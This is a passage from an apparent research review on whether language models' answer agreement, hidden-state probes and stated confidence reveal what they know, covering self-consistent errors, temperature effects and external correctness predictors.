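| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 22 | 25 |

Post-training caused most of the damage, and the chat format added a little. Every model also became more accurate, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the damage.

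The evidence conflicts for post-trained models that reason. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models reasoning step by step were underconfident on grade-school maths and overconfident on competition maths. But Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) report in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that agreement stays well calibrated on long answers to science and maths questions. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven datasets, with ten samples per prompt. Agreement on the final answer worked well, but verbal confidence, P(True) and a method based on token probabilities did not.

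Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately, so each sample was a yes or a no. One of their main measures is the correlation between confidence and success rate, which can be high even when confidence is always off by the same amount. A model that was right 80% of the time at 60% agreement, 90% at 70% and 100% at 80% would have a perfect correlation, although it was underconfident by 20 points throughout. So reasoning might make the level of agreement a poor estimate of how often the model is right, while answers with more agreement are still more likely to be right.

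Agreement can also predict correctness even if the model has no information about its own answer distribution. Different mistakes in a calculation often lead to different wrong totals, while correct calculations all reach the same one. If a third of the runs are correct and the rest go wrong in different ways, the right answer will still be the most common. This would explain why the base models' most common answers to grade-school problems were nearly always right even when agreement was weak.

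### Reading the spread before the answer

Researchers had looked for this kind of foresight inside models before Nakkiran and colleagues proposed their theory. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict from a single hidden state whether a question's semantic entropy would be high or low. They labelled each question by sampling ten answers and measuring how much the answers varied in meaning, so they didn't need to know which were right. They tested the probes on TriviaQA, BioASQ and two other question sets.

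For short answers, probes on the hidden state at the end of the answer had an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, did only slightly worse.

Some of that success follows from how language models work. The model computes the probabilities for its first token from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question. If the answer is just "Paris", the first token nearly determines the answer, so that hidden state must contain much of the answer distribution. Full-sentence answers are a better test because many begin with "The" whatever the answer is. Kossen and colleagues found that the probes still worked on sentence-length answers from Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, often best in the middle layers.

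A probe could also succeed by recognising the type of question. Yes-or-no questions allow few distinct meanings, so they tend to have low entropy. Kossen and colleagues suspected that this explained some very high scores for Llama-2-7B on BioASQ, which contains many such questions.

To check that the probes weren't relying only on shortcuts like this, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had mostly been around 0.9, also fell, although the probe had never been trained on prompts with passages. So the probe was responding to more than the topic of the question. But adding the answer is a large, visible change to the prompt, and any competent reader could predict its effect. The study didn't compare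 the probe with a separate model reading the same prompt, so it can't show how much of the signal was specific to Llama.

Consistent with the theory, the probes detected wrong answers better than probes trained directly on correctness when the tasks were unfamiliar and the answers short. The advantage was 8 to 11 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) for three models. Kossen and colleagues suggest this is because the spread of answers is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either kind of probe.

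Later results are mixed. In *Shed-Hd*, Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the uncertainty of each token in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's answers. On unfamiliar datasets, the network beat both the entropy probes and the correctness probes. However, *Beyond Tokens* (2026) found that hidden states cluster by the probability of the meaning the model is about to express. Its evidence is a two-dimensional plot, which can't show how precisely the hidden states encode that probability.

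### How much self-knowledge does this require?

The evidence that agreement reflects self-knowledge is strongest for base models that answer directly. Their hidden states contain information about the answers they will give, and how often they give an answer matches how likely it is to be right. Calibration tends to fail when an adapter can't easily learn to predict the model's answers.

But in Nakkiran and colleagues' technical sense, a model "knows" its answer distribution if a small addition to the model could compute that distribution. An engineer could likewise measure a loaded die and calculate that it will land on six 70% of the time. The die's physical state determines that number, but nothing in the die estimates it. A language model differs because training may have used information about its confidence to correct its probabilities. Once those probabilities are right, however, there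 is nothing left to correct, so the finished model doesn't need to compute its confidence.

The results therefore support the first of the four claims, that agreement predicts correctness, for base models that answer directly. They only partly support the second, that agreement carries information specific to the model. An answer distribution is defined for a single model, but two models trained on similar text could have nearly the same distribution, and both could give more varied answers to hard questions.

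The third claim, that the model can use or report the information, is untested here. An adapter or a probe can extract the information, but neither experiment tested whether the model itself could use it, for example to decide when to look something up. The results also don't bear on the fourth claim, because none of these experiments traced a model's report back to the state it describes. Nakkiran and colleagues explicitly leave stated confidence out of their theory.

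Most models in use today have been post-trained, and many reason before they answer, so the theory gives no reason to expect them to be calibrated. The theory doesn't rule out calibration either, and how often o1-preview repeated an answer did roughly match how often the answer was correct. But when agreement predicts correctness well for a reasoning model, that isn't evidence that the model foresaw its answers.

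In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems. They looked at the model's probabilities for the first token, before any reasoning, and tested whether its majority answer was more likely to be right when these probabilities were more concentrated. The average AUROC was 0.59 for the original model, 0.64 for a version trained to imitate a larger reasoning model token by token, and 0.32 for a version trained with reinforcement learning.

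A score of 0.32 is worse than guessing, but confidence in the first token still carried information about which problems the model could solve, because higher confidence went with worse results. On the largest of the four problem sets, the reinforcement-learning version scored 0.26, so reversing its confidence ranking would have given about 0.74. First-token confidence is a crude signal, since it may mostly reflect how the model tends to begin its reasoning, and a probe on the hidden states might find more. By the end of the reasoning, higher confidence went with better results. When the researchers took a majority vote among only the 10% of runs with the highest token confidence, the reinforcement-learning version's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8%.

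Confidence before reasoning and confidence after it may measure different things. *CALIBER* (2026), a method for training reasoning models to state both, treats the first as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question and the second as an estimate of whether a particular answer is right.

Developers also can't easily recover good confidence estimates by going back to the base model. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested this by using Qwen3 base models to score the answers of the matching reasoning models. On every dataset, these scores did much worse than agreement among the reasoning models' own samples. One likely reason is that long chains of reasoning are very different from the text the base model learned to predict, so its probabilities no longer reflect whether the answer is right.

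## When does agreement fail to show what the model knows?

If all ten replies about the album had given September 14, the counting tool would have reported 100% for a wrong date. The tool would have missed information that the model had if a probe on the model's hidden states had picked out October 23 as the right date, but none of the ten replies had contained it. Both kinds of failure happen. The score can also change while the model's knowledge stays the same.

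### Wrong answers that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if a model repeats it in every sample. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each wrong answer at temperature 0, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and used an entailment classifier to check whether all 16 meant the same thing. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller models, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors, which agreement can't reveal, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

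Estimates of how common these errors are depend on what counts as the same answer. Li and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct gave identical replies in all ten runs for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Pawar and colleagues found that, across seven datasets, 39% to 99% of wrong answers had samples that were all grouped as having the same meaning. The 99% came from the financial summaries, so the grouping probably merged some answers that really differed, as it did for GPT-5.4.

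Tan and colleagues also tested whether other methods could detect these errors. For each of four models, they made one test set in which all the errors were self-consistent and another in which all the errors were inconsistent. The table shows the range of AUROC over the four models and two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions).

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
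|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, tested on the question set it was trained on | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, tested on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy mostly follows from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. An error that never varies has an entropy of about 0, and no right answer can score lower. Some right answers vary, so the ranking is near chance or below it.

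The selection doesn't explain the results for the probes. They did worse on self-consistent errors but still much better than chance, so the hidden states contained some information about these errors that agreement didn't capture. Another model's hidden states could contain more. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors in SciQ, a probe on Qwen's own hidden states scored 0.83, while a probe on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-70B reading the same questions and answers scored 0.87. One likely reason is that models rarely share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5-14B made.

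### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model that always gives September 14 may have learned the wrong date. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors that missing knowledge can't explain. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly all six times, once at temperature 0 and five times at temperature 0.5. Then they put the same questions in two different prompts, one in which a child asks for help with a school project and one in which a student called Bob takes a test that he only needs to pass.

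The models now got some of these questions wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy and the probability of the answer's first token, and chose the threshold for each that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors had certainty above the threshold. With the child prompt on TriviaQA, about 20% of Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

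These errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. Of the confident errors that Llama-3.1-8B made on TriviaQA with at least one of the two prompts, 27% occurred with both. Same-sized random subsets of its errors overlapped by only about 4%.

The models may not have been wrong about what they knew. Language models continue text, and Bob, a student who needs only two right answers out of four, might well give a wrong one, so a high probability could reflect confidence about what Bob would say. But the child prompt gives no such reason to answer wrongly, and the models also made confident errors on it.

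This study used consistency to test for knowledge, counting a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer six times in a row. So the same model can consistently give the right answer in one prompt and a wrong answer in another. An agreement score describes a model's answers to one prompt, and a high score doesn't show what the model would say in a different prompt. *HACK* (2025) likewise treats knowledge and certainty as separate axes for classifying errors.

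### Errors that look like recall from the inside

If a model's hidden states are the same whether its answer is right or wrong, it has no better information about whether the answer is right. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this is roughly true of one kind of error. They had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked later tokens from attending to the person's name and measured how much the probabilities of the answer changed.

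If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning that it depended on something the model had learned about the person. For example, a model might answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because its training text often mentions him and Chicago together. About 16% of LLaMA's errors were associated. The table shows how well different methods separated each kind of LLaMA error from right answers, measured by AUROC.

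| Method | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Cheang and colleagues also tried to train LLaMA to decline questions it would get wrong. It declined 82% of new questions when trained and tested on other errors, but only 33% when trained and tested on associated errors.

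One study concludes that hidden states mainly indicate whether a model is recalling something it has learned, and are much less informative about whether the answer is true. This matters most for well-known people, because errors based on learned associations made up about 29% of LLaMA's errors about the most popular people in the dataset but only about 1% of its errors about the least popular.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, where they trained probes to classify types of error. The probes were good at detecting questions that would draw many different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at detecting questions that a model consistently got wrong (0.59 to 0.67).

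The evidence doesn't rule out that models have some internal sign of these errors. Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors because they resembled right answers in one respect, which makes other similarities more likely, but their best probe still did better than chance. Tan and colleagues' probes did even better on self-consistent errors, although some of their success may have come from the questions, which were more varied than four fixed sentence templates.

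The source of the signal may also change between questions. According to *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), the signal comes mainly from the flow of information from question to answer when a model has the relevant knowledge, and mainly from the text of the answer when it doesn't.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) looked at questions that one model answered correctly and another got wrong. On factual questions of this kind, a probe on a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness about 5% better than a probe on another model's hidden states. The probe had no such advantage on maths questions. So a model's hidden states seem to contain a little information specific to that model about whether it will recall a fact correctly.

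### Right answers that sampling misses

Agreement can also understate what a model knows. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and used a probe to choose one. The probe used the hidden state at the words stating the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. With Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, choosing answers this way raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some types of question, including those where the model was usually wrong but occasionally right.

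Part of that gain came from how the questions were grouped. If researchers group questions because a model usually gets them wrong, choosing its most common answer will nearly always fail, so many other ways of choosing will do better. However, the probe also raised overall accuracy on all three tasks tested.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the idea more precise by defining knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. They give every candidate answer a score and then calculate

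K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

Suppose the candidates for the album are two ways of writing October 23 and three wrong dates, which makes six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. If the right answer has the higher score in four of them, K is 0.67.

K depends on the method used to score the answers. Gekhman and colleagues compared a probe on the model's hidden states with three scores based on its output probabilities: the answer's probability, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). They say a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states has a higher average K than any score based on its outputs, by a statistically significant margin.

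The study tested three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. It sampled 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1 and added the right answer if it hadn't appeared. In all three models, K was higher for the probe than for any output score, by an average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. The right answer's probability was therefore probably below about 0.3%, so a consistency-based estimator would give it no support with any practical number of samples.

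This is a strong result, but "knowledge" here means something a trained classifier can extract. Recognising an answer is also easier than producing it. The probe learned from about 2,000 questions of the same four kinds, so it may have picked up general signs of a plausible answer as well as stored facts. The definition refers to every possible output score, but the experiment could test only three, and a better score might close some of the gap.

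### Questions with several right answers

"Name a city in France" has many right answers. A model that named ten different cities in ten runs would reach the maximum semantic entropy without making a mistake. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from the question itself aleatoric, and it remains however much a model knows. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, as when a model guesses a date. Semantic entropy measures both together, which is why correct but different programs looked like uncertainty in the 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues.

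*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Yadkori et al., 2024) proposes a way to tell, using only the model's outputs, whether its answers vary because the question has several right answers or because the model is guessing. The method is to put an earlier answer into the prompt and ask the question again. If the model knows that the question has several right answers, seeing one of them shouldn't change the next answer much. If it is guessing, it may copy that answer.

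Mutual information measures how much a model's second answer depends on its first. It is 0 when the first answer gives no information about the second. Suppose two models each answer A half the time and B half the time when they see no earlier answer, so both have a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats. After seeing an earlier answer, the first model still gives each answer half the time, so its mutual information is 0. The second model repeats the answer it has just seen 90% of the time, so its mutual information is 0.37 nats.

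Yadkori and colleagues prove that the mutual information is a lower limit on how far the model's answers are from the true distribution, if true answers don't depend on one another. But a lower limit can be 0 for a model that is badly wrong. If a model answers September 14 whatever the prompt contains, the method finds no dependence and so no epistemic uncertainty. A model that is easily swayed could also copy an earlier answer even though it knows the correct one.

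Ambiguity causes a further problem for estimators that rely on a single answer distribution. Suppose a model answers A half the time and B the other half. The entropy is 0.69 nats whether both answers are right and equally common, which makes the distribution perfect, or only A is right, which makes half the answers wrong. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025), Tomov and colleagues tested estimators on ambiguous questions, using how often facts occur together in text to estimate the true distribution of answers. Estimators that worked well on unambiguous questions were close to chance on these, including ones that used hidden states or several models.

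Pawar and colleagues' results are less clear-cut. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, standard semantic entropy scored 0.62 for GPT-5.4, no worse than on several of their other datasets. They also tested a method that splits uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The epistemic part alone scored 0.62, against 0.63 for the undivided entropy, so the split didn't help. For 39% of the wrong answers on AmbigQA, the samples all had the same meaning. This was the smallest share in any of their datasets, as one would expect if ambiguous questions draw more varied answers.

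### Changing the temperature

Changing the temperature changes how often a model gives each answer, but it doesn't change the model's weights. At temperature T, sampling software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a single token settles the answer about the album, and the three dates have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1.

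| Temperature | Share of each date | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91%, 7%, 2% | 0.35 nats |
| 1 | 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.80 nats |
| 2 | 52%, 28%, 20% | 1.02 nats |

The model knows the same things about the album in all three rows, and anyone who knows the sampling temperature can convert one row into another. But changing the temperature can reverse which of two questions looks more uncertain, unlike converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which never changes which of two days was warmer. Suppose one question has two answers at 50% each, and another has one answer at 80% and twenty at 1% each. At temperature 1, the second question has the higher entropy, 1.10 nats against 0.69. At temperature 0.5, its entropy falls to 0.03, while the first question stays at 0.69.

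Temperature can change which answer is most common. Suppose a model writes "Paris" 30% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time and "London" 40% of the time, and that the first word determines the rest. At temperature 1, 60% of its answers mean Paris. At temperature 0, it always answers "London" because that is the most likely first word. Orgad and colleagues report that lower temperatures generally produced less truthful answers over repeated trials in their experiments.

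Even the number of self-consistent errors depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-word answer 90% of the time at temperature 1 and the right answer the other 10%. The chance that 15 samples all give the wrong answer is about 21% at temperature 1 and about 83% at 0.5, the temperature Tan and colleagues used. Cheang and colleagues used 0.7 for their agreement test and Pawar and colleagues used 1, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

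A better reply is that temperature 1 is special because pretraining fits the model's probabilities at that setting. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument for calibration applies only there. This reply seems right for base models, and it gives a reason to treat the 0.80 as the model's own uncertainty about its answer and the other two figures as products of the sampling software.

The reply holds only partly after post-training. Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss still fits probabilities at temperature 1, but training with rewards doesn't fit them to how often answers are right at any temperature. The post-trained models in the 2022 study were much better calibrated at temperature 2.5 than at 1. A developer needs answers marked right or wrong to find such a temperature, so the choice reflects those marks as well as the model.

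Training that targets wording can also change the spread of a model's answers. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on several differently worded versions of the same correct answers. The models became less likely to repeat one wrong answer in every run, so some errors that had looked completely certain no longer did. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.73 to 0.84 with the full method. Ordinary fine-tuning without the varied wording reached 0.80, so it accounted for much of the gain.

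### Wrong about the world or wrong about the model

If a model wrongly answers September 14 every time it is asked about the album, its agreement score of 100% still describes its answer distribution correctly. Self-consistent errors are therefore evidence against reading agreement as knowledge of the world, but not against the idea that agreement reflects something the model could know about itself, because the model might still be able to predict that it will always say September 14. The same applies to questions with several right answers. If a model names ten different French cities, they are an accurate sample of what it would say, and it is a mistake to treat their variety as a sign of ignorance.

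Hidden knowledge counts against the view that black-box estimates show what a model knows about itself. If a model's hidden states favour October 23 but its answers never include that date, the answer distribution doesn't fully show what the model has stored. The confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found pose a similar problem, because a score from one prompt can miss an answer that the model reliably gives to another prompt.

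The temperature example also counts against this reading, because what a model knows shouldn't depend on a sampling setting. Once the prompt and temperature are fixed, there is a definite rate at which the model would answer October 23, and a model could be right or wrong about that rate. But a model that was right would be predicting its own behaviour, which is less than knowing everything its weights contain about the album.

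Even perfect self-knowledge may not let a model detect associated errors, in which it follows a misleading association. If its internal state is then nearly the same as when it recalls a fact, an accurate report of that state would express high confidence in both cases. A confident report of a wrong answer therefore doesn't by itself show that the model lacks access to its own states.

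## Can another model judge a model's correctness as well as the model itself can?

A model can predict fairly well which of its own answers are right just by judging how hard each question is. Researchers can test whether it also uses information about its internal state by giving a second model the same evidence and having it predict which of the first model's answers are right. The second model can't access the first one's hidden states, so if it predicts equally well, the first model's success isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

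If a second model predicts the first model's correctness as well as the first does, the first may still have privileged access. It might have a little private information about itself, while the second makes up the difference by being better at judging questions. A strong model may also predict its own correctness better than a weak model does only because it predicts everything better, which could be mistaken for privileged access.

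One remedy is to have two models, A and B, each predict the results of both, and then calculate

self-advantage = ½ × [(A on A − B on A) + (B on B − A on B)]

where "B on A" is the AUROC when B predicts whether A is right. Suppose neither model has privileged access, but A is 0.05 better at every prediction. The first difference is +0.05 and the second is −0.05, so the self-advantage is 0. The 2022 test by Kadavath and colleagues had this design, and its results give a self-advantage of 0.013.

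Similar comparisons for behaviour other than correctness have given mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage for models trained to predict their own behaviour. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped predict it more than other models' explanations did.

### Borrowing another model's confidence

In November 2023, GPT-4 and Claude-v1.3 didn't give users token probabilities. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) tried using a different model's probabilities instead. If GPT-4 answered C to a multiple-choice question, for example, they could use a Llama model's probability for C as the confidence in GPT-4's answer.

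These borrowed probabilities did better than GPT-4's stated confidence on nine of 12 question sets, although they often came from a weaker model. Stated confidence averaged 80.5 across the 12 sets. Random confidence would score only about 7 points lower, so these scores are not on the AUROC scale. Combining stated confidence with the borrowed probabilities raised the average to 84.6 and gave the best results on all 12 sets.

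This surprising result doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked information about itself. It compared GPT-4's stated confidence with another model's probabilities, and GPT-4's own probabilities might have done better than either. The gain from combining the two scores also shows that GPT-4's stated confidence contained information that the other model's probabilities didn't. That information could have been about GPT-4's own state, or it could have come from a stronger model's better knowledge of the subject.

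### Two models that predict each other

Xiao and colleagues compared how well a model and other models predict its correctness when they have equal evidence. They had models answer MMLU questions in free text, and a judge model with access to the right answers marked their answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether a named model's answer was right. Each training set contained about 10,000 of one target model's marked answers, and each test used about 3,500 new questions. The confidence score was the probability that the fine-tuned model gave to "yes".

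The table shows the AUROC when the predictor was given the target's response and when it was given only the question.

| Predictor and target | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen predicts Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama predicts Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama predicts Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen predicts Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When the predictors saw the responses, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. But Qwen is also better at MMLU (83.5% correct, against Llama's 78.3%), so it can spot some of Llama's wrong answers from its own knowledge of the subject. Comparing what the models know about each other requires hiding the responses, so that neither predictor can check them.

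Qwen was also better at judging Llama's answers than its own. One likely reason is that a model's false beliefs affect its judgements as well as its answers. If Qwen has learned the wrong date for the album, it will give that date and then rate it as correct.

Without the responses, the two models predicted Llama's results about equally well. Xiao and colleagues highlight accuracies of 77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen. These figures are not very informative, because Llama gets about 78% of the questions right and a predictor that always answered "yes" would be about as accurate as either model. AUROC is more useful here because that predictor would score only 0.5.

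The self-advantage without the responses was 0.013, the same as in 2022. Xiao and colleagues also tested two pairs of smaller models and found a self-advantage of 0.009 for Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. With 3,500 questions, differences this small could easily be chance, and the two smaller pairs share a model. But all of them are positive, so the results are compatible with either no privileged access or a very small amount. With the responses, the self-advantage for the two large models was −0.016.

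Fine-tuning could have hidden a model's access to its own state, so Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison with five models they hadn't trained to predict correctness. Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 when predicting its own correctness and between 0.819 and 0.844 when predicting the other four models'. Mistral-7B did better on itself, scoring 0.633, than on the others, where it scored at most 0.553. Self-prediction had no consistent advantage, and the most capable models were generally the best predictors.

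### Learning from eight models' records

If predicting correctness doesn't require access to the target's state, a predictor might learn it better from many models than from one. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded MMLU answers from eight models and compared it with versions that were each trained on one model's answers. The predictor trained on all eight had a higher AUROC for every target, averaging 0.866 against 0.825. When the target was Qwen3-8B itself, the predictor trained on all eight scored 0.867, and the version trained only on Qwen3-8B's own answers scored 0.835.

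The general predictor had about eight times as much training data, which could explain part of its lead. To test this, Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds of predictor until more training stopped helping. For Llama3.1-8B, the general predictor still led by 0.912 to 0.894. But longer training doesn't make up for having fewer examples, so the extra data may still be what helps.

The next table shows how the AUROC for Llama3.1-8B depended on what the predictor saw.

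| Input | Trained on Llama's record | Trained on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and answer letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The answer letter lets a predictor use its own knowledge of the subject, and the full response also helps by adding reasoning and wording. When the predictor saw only the question, other models' records still raised the score by 0.046. Llama3.1-8B scored only 0.728 when it predicted its own results from the question, so other models' records were more useful than access to Llama's hidden states.

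When Xiao and colleagues removed the target model's name from the version given only answer letters, the AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847. The general predictor also worked on models outside its training data. Its AUROC was 0.876 for Phi-3-mini, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on that model's own record. On Qwen3-32B, both kinds of predictor scored about 0.88, and the model's own P(True) scored slightly lower, at 0.861.

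The general predictor wasn't trained on TriviaQA, but it ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a predictor that was. Its confidence was less accurate, off by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 for the specialised predictor. Adjusting it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 3.1 points. So what it had learned about ranking answers transferred to new questions, but its estimate of how often models are right didn't.

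Xiao and colleagues conclude that estimating confidence reliably is a skill that works across models and doesn't rely on introspection. There is good evidence that an estimator can do well without introspection. The evidence on whether models have any private information is weaker, because a predictor with a large record of answers already graded as right or wrong could outperform a model that had such information.

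### An external estimator for closed models

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, applied the same idea to recent commercial models. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 32,419 marked responses from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The fine-tuned model, Pinocchio, reads the question and the first 800 characters of the response. The prompt can also name the target model and the benchmark (the test set the question comes from). Pinocchio estimates the probability that the response is right, without sampling from the target.

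On 1,953 new responses, Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the target models' stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence with graded answers and adding response length raised that AUROC only to 0.649. Pinocchio's confidence was off by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 30 for the stated confidence before adjustment and 1 to 3 after it, so Pinocchio's clear advantage is in ranking answers.

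Pinocchio also worked on 13 models that weren't in its training data. Its AUROC ranged from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and was 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, which came out after Pinocchio was trained. For these models the prompt left out the target's name, so Pinocchio had no record of the target, and it had no access to the target's hidden states either. Its probabilities were less reliable than its rankings. For four open models, the probabilities were off by 21 to 30 points until Hayes and colleagues adjusted them using 100 marked answers per model.

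These results show that an external estimator can be very useful, but the comparison with self-prediction isn't fair. Pinocchio learned from tens of thousands of marked answers, while the target models stated their confidence without any such training. A fair test would train a target model on the same marked answers and compare the two, as Xiao and colleagues did.

The names of the benchmark and the target model in the prompt also account for part of the score. Without them, the AUROC fell to 0.813. Removing only the target's name reduced it to 0.850, so the benchmark's name mattered more. This makes sense because the models got 17% of the questions right on one benchmark and 88% on another. A predictor that ranked responses only by their benchmark's average success rate would score about 0.75 on this test set.

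Pinocchio uses more than the difficulty of the question. Hayes and colleagues found 397 questions that some models answered correctly and others didn't, and tested whether Pinocchio could rank the responses to the same question. Difficulty can't help with this because it is the same for each response. The AUROC was 0.726, so the responses themselves contained useful information.

Some of that information may be in how the models write. Pinocchio still scored 0.805 when the question was left blank, although it was given the names of the benchmark and the model. It wasn't simply detecting expressions of doubt, since removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" changed the AUROC by less than 0.001, and adding them lowered it by 0.006.

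### Sampling methods on hard questions

Hayes and colleagues first tested agreement using samples from a stand-in model, because repeated sampling from commercial models is expensive. This is weak evidence, since a stand-in's answers needn't vary in the same way as the target's. They then drew ten answers per question from LLaMA-3.1-8B itself, on 700 hard questions from seven benchmarks. The table compares the AUROC of semantic entropy, whichever of four other sampling methods did best on each benchmark, and Pinocchio on the same model's responses.

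| Benchmark | Right answers out of 100 | Semantic entropy | Best other sampling method | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 2 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| BBEH (reasoning) | 3 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| OmniMath (olympiad maths) | 6 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 14 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 29 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 43 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
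| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 53 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| All 700 questions | 21 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Over all 700 questions, semantic entropy was no better than guessing, and drawing 40 samples instead of 10 didn't help. The same software scored 0.74 on TriviaQA, so the problem was specific to these questions. Hayes and colleagues suggest two causes. The model may repeat the same wrong line of reasoning in every sample, and an entailment classifier trained on pairs of short sentences may group long answers badly. If the second cause matters, the low scores partly reflect the grouping software rather than how much the model's answers varied.

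The overall scores exaggerate Pinocchio's lead. LLaMA was right 2% of the time on one benchmark and 53% on another, so ranking the responses by benchmark alone would give an AUROC of 0.81, the same as Pinocchio's. Sampling methods don't receive the benchmark's name. Averaging the separate scores from the seven benchmarks removes this advantage, and Pinocchio then leads the best single sampling method by 0.75 to 0.63. This comparison is still rough, because the scores for SimpleQA, BBEH and OmniMath each depend on six or fewer right answers.

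### Cues in the question

Outside predictors may succeed because most of the information they need is in the question. Seo and colleagues used a small text encoder given only the question, and they conclude that earlier studies greatly overstated how much a model's own awareness contributes to predicting its errors. If a probe's score comes mainly from the topic and format of the question, a probe on another model should do about as well.

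Ashuach and colleagues tested how much of the question a probe needs. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, so the album question might become "This text discusses the RIAA, Carrie Underwood and *Cry Pretty*". They gave this text to the target model and trained a probe to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. On three sets of factual questions, the probe kept between 54% and 75% of its advantage over guessing. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the probe did no better than chance, as expected when the difficulty depends on the calculation rather than the words.

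This could mean that the probes mostly recognise easy topics. But even a probe that only uses names could be using information specific to the target model, because it reads that model's hidden states. The hidden states for the name "Carrie Underwood", for example, might reflect how much the model has learned about her. Testing this requires a comparison with a probe on another model.

### How agreement between models can hide private information

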